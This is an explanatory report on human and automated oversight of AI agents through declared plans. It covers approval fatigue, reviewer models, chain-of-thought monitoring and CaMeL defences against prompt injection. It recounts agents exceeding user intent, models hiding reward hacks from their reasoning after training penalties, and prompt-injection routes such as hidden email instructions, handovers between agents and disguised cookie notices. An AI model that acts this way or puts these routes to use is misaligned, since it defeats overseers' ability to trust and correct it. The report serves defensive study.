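| It deletes an old table that the accountant still uses | Only a reader who knows about the accountant | A log of who has used the table recently |
| It changes the live database instead of a test copy | Only if the plan names the database | The connection details |
| It merges 300 different people because their email fields are all blank | Probably not | A count of the affected records |
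| The backup fails and the agent carries on | No | The result of step 1 |
| A customer's comment contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them | No | An action that is not in the plan |

The blank email fields show why one approval at the start is not enough. "Merge customers who have the same email address" sounds sensible, and the employee would probably approve it. The mistake becomes obvious only when the agent has run its search and can report that it is about to merge 300 records into one. A second request for approval is therefore most useful just before a destructive step, when the agent can name the database and the number of records affected. Many databases can also hold a group of changes as provisional and undo them all if necessary, so the agent could carry out the merge, show the employee the result and ask before making it permanent.

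Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log, including one in which an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. In another, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of some code. The agent found matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A plan that listed the branches and their locations would have given the user a good chance to notice any misunderstanding before the agent acted.

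### Do people notice a bad plan?

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested how well people oversee an agent that first writes a plan and then carries it out. They recruited 347 people online, gave each of them six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, and analysed the results of 248 after excluding those who failed attention checks and a few outliers. The agent's plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Of the four groups of participants, one could only read the plans and watch the results, another could edit the plans, another could check and correct each action, and the last could both edit the plans and correct the actions.

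The table compares the first group with the last. "Trusted the plan" is the share of the first group who thought carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct outcomes, no user involvement | Correct outcomes, users edited plans and checked actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
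| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

People trusted nearly all the plans about equally, whether or not the plans worked. The currency plan could never succeed as written because it put two transactions into one step. The software carried out only one action per step, so it always dropped a transaction. A tutorial had explained this rule, and people who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step in two, but only 13% of those with full control got the right outcome.

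By contrast, the plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request when carrying it out. No one could have predicted this error from reading the plan. People who could check each action had a chance to catch it, but over three quarters of them still ended up with the wrong trip.

He and colleagues count trust in a plan as justified only if experts gave the plan full marks. By that measure, participants judged about half of the plans correctly. But the measure unfairly penalizes trust in the credit card plan, which worked 78% of the time despite a flaw on paper. It also gives too much credit for trusting the trip plan. The currency task is the clearest evidence that people overlook flaws, because its plan always failed.

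Editing also damaged some good plans. In the alarm task, the success rate was 95% without user involvement and 75% when people could edit the plan but not correct the actions. Across all six tasks, outcomes were correct 56% of the time with full user control and 54% with no involvement, which is not a significant difference. Involvement also made the work more mentally demanding. Most participants made some effort, since 104 of the 121 who could edit plans changed at least one.

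The agent in this study used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model that made mistakes current agents would mostly avoid. It failed in 235 of the 717 cases where it had a top-rated plan. In about half of these failures it filled in a wrong detail, and in about half it could not produce a valid action. The participants also had little at stake, earning a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. People may read more carefully when the money is their own, but a newer agent's mistakes may be rarer and harder to spot, and people who have seen fifty good plans may not look closely at the next one.

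### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions, up from 93% in the company's earlier account, but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. People seem to consider plans more carefully than single commands, perhaps because they see a plan before the work begins and it describes something they care about. But users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different web page design, so the 39% does not show how many dangerous plans they catch.

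By June 2026, 62% of users had either switched off approval requests in Claude Code at some point or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic therefore ran a trial that measured how many dangerous commands people caught. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, one ordinary approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead. (Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.)

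The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This supports the idea of approval fatigue, but fatigue is only part of the problem, since testers who had seen few requests still missed about five out of six.

Anthropic published the trial to justify a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A programmer whose own files were at risk might do better than 13.6%. But approval prompts could be a reliable safeguard only if the testers were very unrepresentative.

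### Asking less often and adding a second reviewer

The simplest way to reduce fatigue is to run the agent in a sandbox, where it rarely needs to ask for permission. But someone has to set up every new capability, and a task that needs the internet or the user's real files breaks the isolation. An agent in a sandbox could tidy a copy of the shop's database, for example, but a person would still have to decide whether to apply the changes to the real one.

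Another option is to grade actions by how easily someone can undo them. Claude Code's "auto mode" lets the agent read and search files without asking, and also edit files inside the current project, because programmers normally keep earlier versions they can restore. A second AI model reviews actions with more potential for harm, including most shell commands and anything that affects outside systems. In the database example, this would let the agent count duplicates freely but not delete a table.

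The reviewing model replaces the person who would have clicked "approve". It makes a quick yes-or-no decision first and reasons at length only about actions it would otherwise block. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In Anthropic's trial, the reviewing model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so having them review every command as well would have raised the total to 943, a gain of less than one percentage point. A person who saw only a few difficult cases might contribute more, but the trial did not test this.

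The reviewing model is worse at catching mistakes that agents make while trying to help. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the model missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The model also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. An approved plan could help. If the shop's employee has approved a plan that includes deleting "customers_old", the reviewer has clear evidence of consent to delete that table but no other.

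Results from ordinary use also favour auto mode but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An outside company, Apollo Research, attacked the reviewer with artificial examples. Anthropic used some of these to improve the reviewer, which then missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%.

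Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is sensible only if such reviews are rare enough for people to concentrate on them. For the shop's database, the employee could reasonably approve the plan once and then approve each permanent deletion, while a second model reviews everything else.

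### Does the written plan reflect what drives the agent?

Approving a plan makes sense only if the plan is connected to what the agent will do. In the systems built by Microsoft and by He and colleagues, it is, because the software uses the approved steps as instructions. The agent's stated reasons are less reliable. It may write that it is deleting a table because nobody uses it, when something else in its input led to the deletion.

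The best evidence on this comes from chains of thought, the reasoning that many language models generate before they answer. Like a declared plan, a chain of thought is text describing what the model is doing, and researchers can compare it with the model's behaviour. It differs from a declared plan because the model generates it while working on the problem, and the user may not see it.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models mention a hint in their written reasoning when a hint included with the question changes their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. A person who read the reasoning would therefore usually not have learned why the model chose its answer.

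Written reasoning can still be very useful for catching misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. They found that reading the second model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and results. The two findings are compatible because a written plan to cheat is important evidence, even though a model may cheat without writing one.

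Anthropic's reviewing model, by contrast, sees only the user's messages and the actions the agent is trying to take, not the agent's explanations. The company withheld the explanations so that an agent could not talk the reviewer into approving an action, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. In the company's tests on actions that went too far, the reviewer performed worse when it also saw the agent's messages and tool outputs. Vandoulas's proposed protocol ignores agents' reasons on similar grounds. Explanations seem more useful for finding admissions of misconduct than for deciding whether to permit an action.

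### When training punishes candour

A developer who finds a model writing about cheating may be tempted to train it to stop writing about it. In October 2026, Google reported the effects of a penalty for taking shortcuts that was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the case, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives further details.

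The shortcuts were "reward hacks", in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. A programming model might write code that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers. Over the training run, words associated with such tricks became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

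Suppose a sample of the model's work contained 100 hacks at the start, and that the number of hacks also rose by 26%. At the start, the model would have openly discussed 89 hacks and not mentioned 11. By the end, it would openly discuss 80 of the 126 hacks and not mention 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would see slightly fewer hacks than before and might conclude that the model was improving, although the number of hidden hacks had quadrupled.

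This small training run did not contribute to any model Google released. The company compared it with a similar run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. In that second run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which researchers penalised models for admitting in their output that they had cheated. The models then left the admission out of their reasoning too. A declared plan is also output, so training an agent to avoid plans that users reject might teach it to make better plans, or it might teach it to leave out the parts that users object to. In the database example, the agent could write "remove outdated records" instead of "delete customers who have not ordered for three years".

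A user can safely reject a bad plan, because the rejection does not by itself train the model. But if a developer later uses such rejections as a training signal, the model could learn to leave risky steps out of its plans. It would be better to penalise the harmful action, or a mismatch between plan and action, than the sentence that disclosed the action. This is only a partial solution, because an agent that expects a penalty for an action still has a reason to hide it. But an agent that discloses a risky step would not do worse than one that takes the same step without mentioning it.

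Both Google and Anthropic have made this mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic's procedures failed to prevent several similar incidents.

Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such mistake. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied how much models can work out without writing anything down, and how well they can control what they write, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Better basic training improved the first ability, and further training by trial and error could increase the second. The researchers consider these measures imperfect but expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as the models grow more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How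 AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening. Supervisors will therefore increasingly have to rely on the parts of a plan they can compare with the agent's actions, such as the names of the tables it will delete.

### Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone should get a loan. An agent that tidies a shop's customer database would not normally count as high-risk.

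The people in charge of a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The article does not generally require a person to approve a plan or action in advance. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where at least two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

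These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

An "approve" button lets an overseer stop an action, but Anthropic's trial suggests that the button alone is weak evidence that oversight works. A company could gather better evidence by occasionally inserting harmless test requests that look dangerous and recording how many its overseers catch.

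## Holding a software agent to its declared plan

When the shop's employee approves a plan for tidying the customer database, the agent can still depart from it. The shop could compare a log of the agent's actions with the plan afterwards. It could check each action just before it runs and stop any that break a rule. Or it could use software that can run only the actions in the plan.

| Method | When it deals with a departure from the plan | Main weakness |
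|---|---|---|
| Compare the log with the plan | After the action | The damage may be permanent |
| Check each action | Just before the action | It stops only what somebody wrote a rule against |
| Run only planned actions | Before the agent starts | The agent can't respond to anything the plan did not foresee |

### How often agents follow their own plans

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans for web browsing, software repairs and simulated household tasks. The researchers gave each plan as advice to an ordinary agent, which chose one action at a time. A program then matched the agent's actions to the plan and counted a run as faithful only if the agent had carried out every checkable step in the declared order.

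The share of faithful runs ranged from 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software repairs to 68% for DeepSeek-V4 on one of the two web benchmarks. Agents were less likely to keep to longer plans. On the same web benchmark, Qwen3.6-35B kept to 66% of its shortest plans but only 5% of those with more than ten steps. Some decline is expected because each added step is another chance to deviate. An agent that carries out each step as declared 90% of the time will keep to 73% of three-step plans and 35% of ten-step plans.

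An agent fails this test if it skips any step, even a needless one, but the test doesn't check for added actions. An agent that completes every step and also emails the customer list to a stranger passes, though the shop would care far more about that email than about a skipped step.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, used a score that also covers additions. They examined 21,120 runs by coding agents, most of which had instructions to follow some version of a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. (The researchers supplied these plans, so the agents had not declared them.) The score is

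compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur, and order is the share that occur in the right sequence. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the total number of planned and unplanned phases. An agent that finds the code and fixes it, but skips reproduction and testing, gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.63 overall. An agent that completes all four phases and then submits its change to the project without being asked gets 1, 1 and 0.8, or 0.93 overall. Because a high score can hide a serious unplanned action, an overseer should list unplanned actions separately.

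Departures from a plan can also be sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase when a bug was easy. Agents fixed some bugs only when they had no plan. With the standard plan, they had to write a test to reproduce the bug, and they wrote a faulty one and kept trying to satisfy it. Agents may also lose track of a plan as error messages and file contents pile up after it. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success rates for all four models. A low compliance score is a reason to look at a run more closely, but it doesn't show that the agent deceived anyone.

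### Checking each action before it runs

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for writing rules that software applies while an agent is running. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule for the shop might be:

- Trigger: the agent is about to delete a table.
- Condition: the approved plan does not name that table.
- Response: ask the employee.

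A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action or make the language model reconsider. The rules in the researchers' tests described general dangers and did not refer to any particular plan. To hold an agent to its declared plan, somebody has to turn the plan into rules, as in the shop example.

The researchers gave a coding agent 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories. They report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe runs. By their counts, the agent tried to run code 422 times and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. The rate rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 harmless, so about one flag in six was false.

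In tests with a robot agent, the rules stopped every hazardous task. They also reduced the share of safe tasks that the robot completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, which is negligible for a coding agent whose average run lasted 25 seconds. But if a rule's response is to ask a person, the agent has to wait for an answer.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing. They also gave OpenAI's o1 model a tenth of the examples and had it write rules, which caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some of o1's rules protected only the files named in its examples.

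### CaMeL: a plan that outside data cannot rewrite

Debenedetti and co-authors introduced CaMeL in 2025 to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works. CaMeL uses two language models, called the planner and the reader here. The planner sees the user's request but no outside data, and it writes the plan as a short program. The reader extracts information from outside data but cannot use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

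Suppose a user asks the assistant to find the plumber's address in the latest email and tell the plumber that the user will be home on Tuesday. A simplified program might be:

```
message = read_latest_email()
address = ask_reader("plumber's email address", message)
send_email(to=address, text="I will be home on Tuesday.")
```

The email might contain a hidden instruction to forward all the user's mail to a stranger. An ordinary agent reads the email before choosing its next action, so the instruction may change what it does. CaMeL's planner finishes the program before the assistant opens the email. The program has no forwarding step, so the interpreter cannot run one.

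The hidden line could still cause the reader to return the stranger's address. The program would then run exactly as planned and send the note to the wrong person. To guard against this, the interpreter records where data came from, and a security policy can require the user's approval before the assistant writes to an unknown address taken from an email. Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and Willison worries about approval fatigue.

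### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in teams where one agent divides a task and passes the parts to others. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with hidden instructions in the data, and ran 949 attacks on each model. They used no security policies, so the fixed programs provided all the protection.

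| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With CaMeL, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all of the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that this result does not make it immune, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition had some success against every leading model.

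The few attacks that still worked all exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a database of job applicants contained a hidden instruction to email their details to an outsider. The first agent put a summary of the database into its message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The second agent's planner therefore received the hidden instruction and added the email to its program. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded.

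CaMeL lowered the share of tasks that agents completed on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most of the tasks that agents no longer completed needed a step they could identify only after seeing some data. In the plumber example, the email might say that the new address is in an attachment, but the program has no step for opening one.

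*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a larger loss. Its researchers adapted CaMeL's published code to run on the original AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the researchers' own system, SecureClaw. Neither group is neutral, since SecureClaw competes with CaMeL and one of CaMeL's creators co-wrote the study by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

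Enforcing a plan does not have to lower performance. Oota and colleagues also tested software that enforced the structure of the plans it was given, and success rose from 48% to 92% on household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. The best method for household tasks tried several plans and kept the most promising result, so extra attempts may explain part of that gain. Most of this software could use what it saw while carrying out the plan. CaMeL's losses therefore seem to come mainly from planning without seeing the data, which also makes it secure.

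The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote branches in advance for whatever might happen, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Its plans were programs that averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Few users would read such a program before approving it, so the plan constrains the agent but users learn little from it.

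Outside data can also influence which branch of an agent's program runs. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent to an attacker's website. The agent was still following its program, because closing cookie notices was a planned step.

### A plan so vague that any action fits it

Suppose the shop's agent declares that it will "clean up customer data where appropriate". It could then delete a few duplicates or every customer in the database, and pass a check against the plan either way. A CaMeL program has to name its tools, but it can be vague too. It might delete every record that the reader considers outdated, which leaves the important decision to the model that attackers can reach.

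*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. When the evidence is missing, the check should return "undecidable". The shop could apply a simpler test before work starts by asking which actions would break the plan. If nobody can name one, the agent should write a more specific plan that lists the tables it will change and the maximum number of records it will delete.

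The more detailed a plan is, the more often an honest agent will depart from it. Drone operators face the same problem when they decide how much airspace to book. Vague instructions can also produce rules that are too strict. When Wang and colleagues asked o1 for a rule against unsafe pouring of liquids, its rule banned all pouring, including watering plants.

### A harmful plan followed exactly

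In one test of AgentSpec, a robot was told to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The robot's plan was to find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop and pour. If the robot does all this, comparing the log with the plan gives it a perfect score. CaMeL would not stop the robot either, because it treats the user's request as trusted.

An AgentSpec rule stopped the robot at the last step, because the laptop was not on a list of things the robot was allowed to pour water on. This one rule prevented 96 hazardous scenarios. The rule works because it does not depend on the plan. If the robot declares its plan in advance, software could also apply the rule to the whole plan before the robot picks up the mug. An early check is more valuable when the first steps can do damage, as when an agent plans to delete a table and then rebuild it.

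### A plan that has to change

Suppose an agent plans to open a sales file, add up the figures and email the total to the manager, but the file is missing. If the agent uses a copy from another folder, that counts as a breach under a strict comparison with the plan, although many managers would be pleased. A CaMeL program stops unless the planner wrote a branch for a missing file.

Letting an agent write a new plan gives attackers another way to misdirect it. An attacker might use a false error message to report that a file has moved to an address the attacker controls, and an agent that plans its next steps from that message will go there. *Kaer* (2026) describes a system that tries to make replanning safe in teams of agents. The system solved the same 8 of 14 test tasks with each of two GPT-5.6 models. It replans only when a step reports failure. In a task about customer complaints, the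 first plan left out some necessary data, but every step reported success, so Kaer never replanned.

A false success can also be less obvious. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return data for similar machines or dates when they could not find the data requested. The program that had asked for the data sometimes continued without detecting the substitution.

One practical solution is to let the agent amend its plan, provided it records the change and the reason before it acts. Software could accept minor amendments automatically, such as reading a copy of the same file in a folder the agent may already use. A new recipient, a new tool or a deletion would need fresh approval. The check could then report authorised changes separately from breaches. At each step, the agent should also confirm that it has the right data, for instance by comparing the dates in the file with those in the request.

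### Effects that the log does not show

The agent's plan might include running the shop's monthly clean-up script. The agent runs it, and the log records that the script finished without errors. But somebody changed the script last week, and it now also deletes old invoices. The log matches the plan, so the comparison reports compliance. The Intent Declaration Primitive would also find a match, because it compares only the names of actions. AgentSpec's rules for coding agents inspect the code the agent is about to run, so they could miss what happens inside a separate script.

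The best evidence would come from the system the agent changed. The database can keep its own record of deleted rows, and the shop can count the invoices before and after the agent runs. The company's mail gateway can record every outgoing email. These records help only if the agent cannot alter them. Conformance monitoring of drones has a similar weakness when the only position reports come from the drone itself.

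### What hashes and signatures can prove

A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of a document. Before the agent starts, the shop could send the hash of its plan to an outside service that records the time. Nobody could then rewrite the plan to match what the agent did without the change being detectable. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that such a record proves a document existed in a particular form by a particular time.

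Registering a plan with an outside service does not prove that it was the only plan. A dishonest operator could register one plan that included a deletion and another that did not, then produce whichever matched the outcome. To prevent this, the service could accept only one plan per task and number any amendments.

Hashes can protect the log as well. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. An operator that holds the signing key could still rewrite the whole chain and sign it again, unless an outsider holds a copy of a recent hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines a hash chain with regular outside copies of recent hashes. It notes that Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the rule on event logs, does not require cryptographic protection against tampering.

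Even a perfect chain protects only the entries that somebody wrote. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval. In the other, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The signed log is identical in both cases, so any check that reads only the log must give the same answer. Since a person approved every email only in the first history, the only correct answer is that the log can't settle whether every email was approved.

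The third email would appear in a mail gateway's record. If a complete record of approvals contained none for it, that one email would disprove the claim. Proving the claim takes much more work, because an auditor needs evidence that the gateway recorded every email and has to match each one to an approval.

Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Dai and co-authors made 28 false changes to the logs kept by an agent's own software, omitting some events and inventing others. A hash chain over those logs detected none of the changes, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. The shop's database log may already provide such an outside record, but the shop should make sure that the agent has no permission to edit it.
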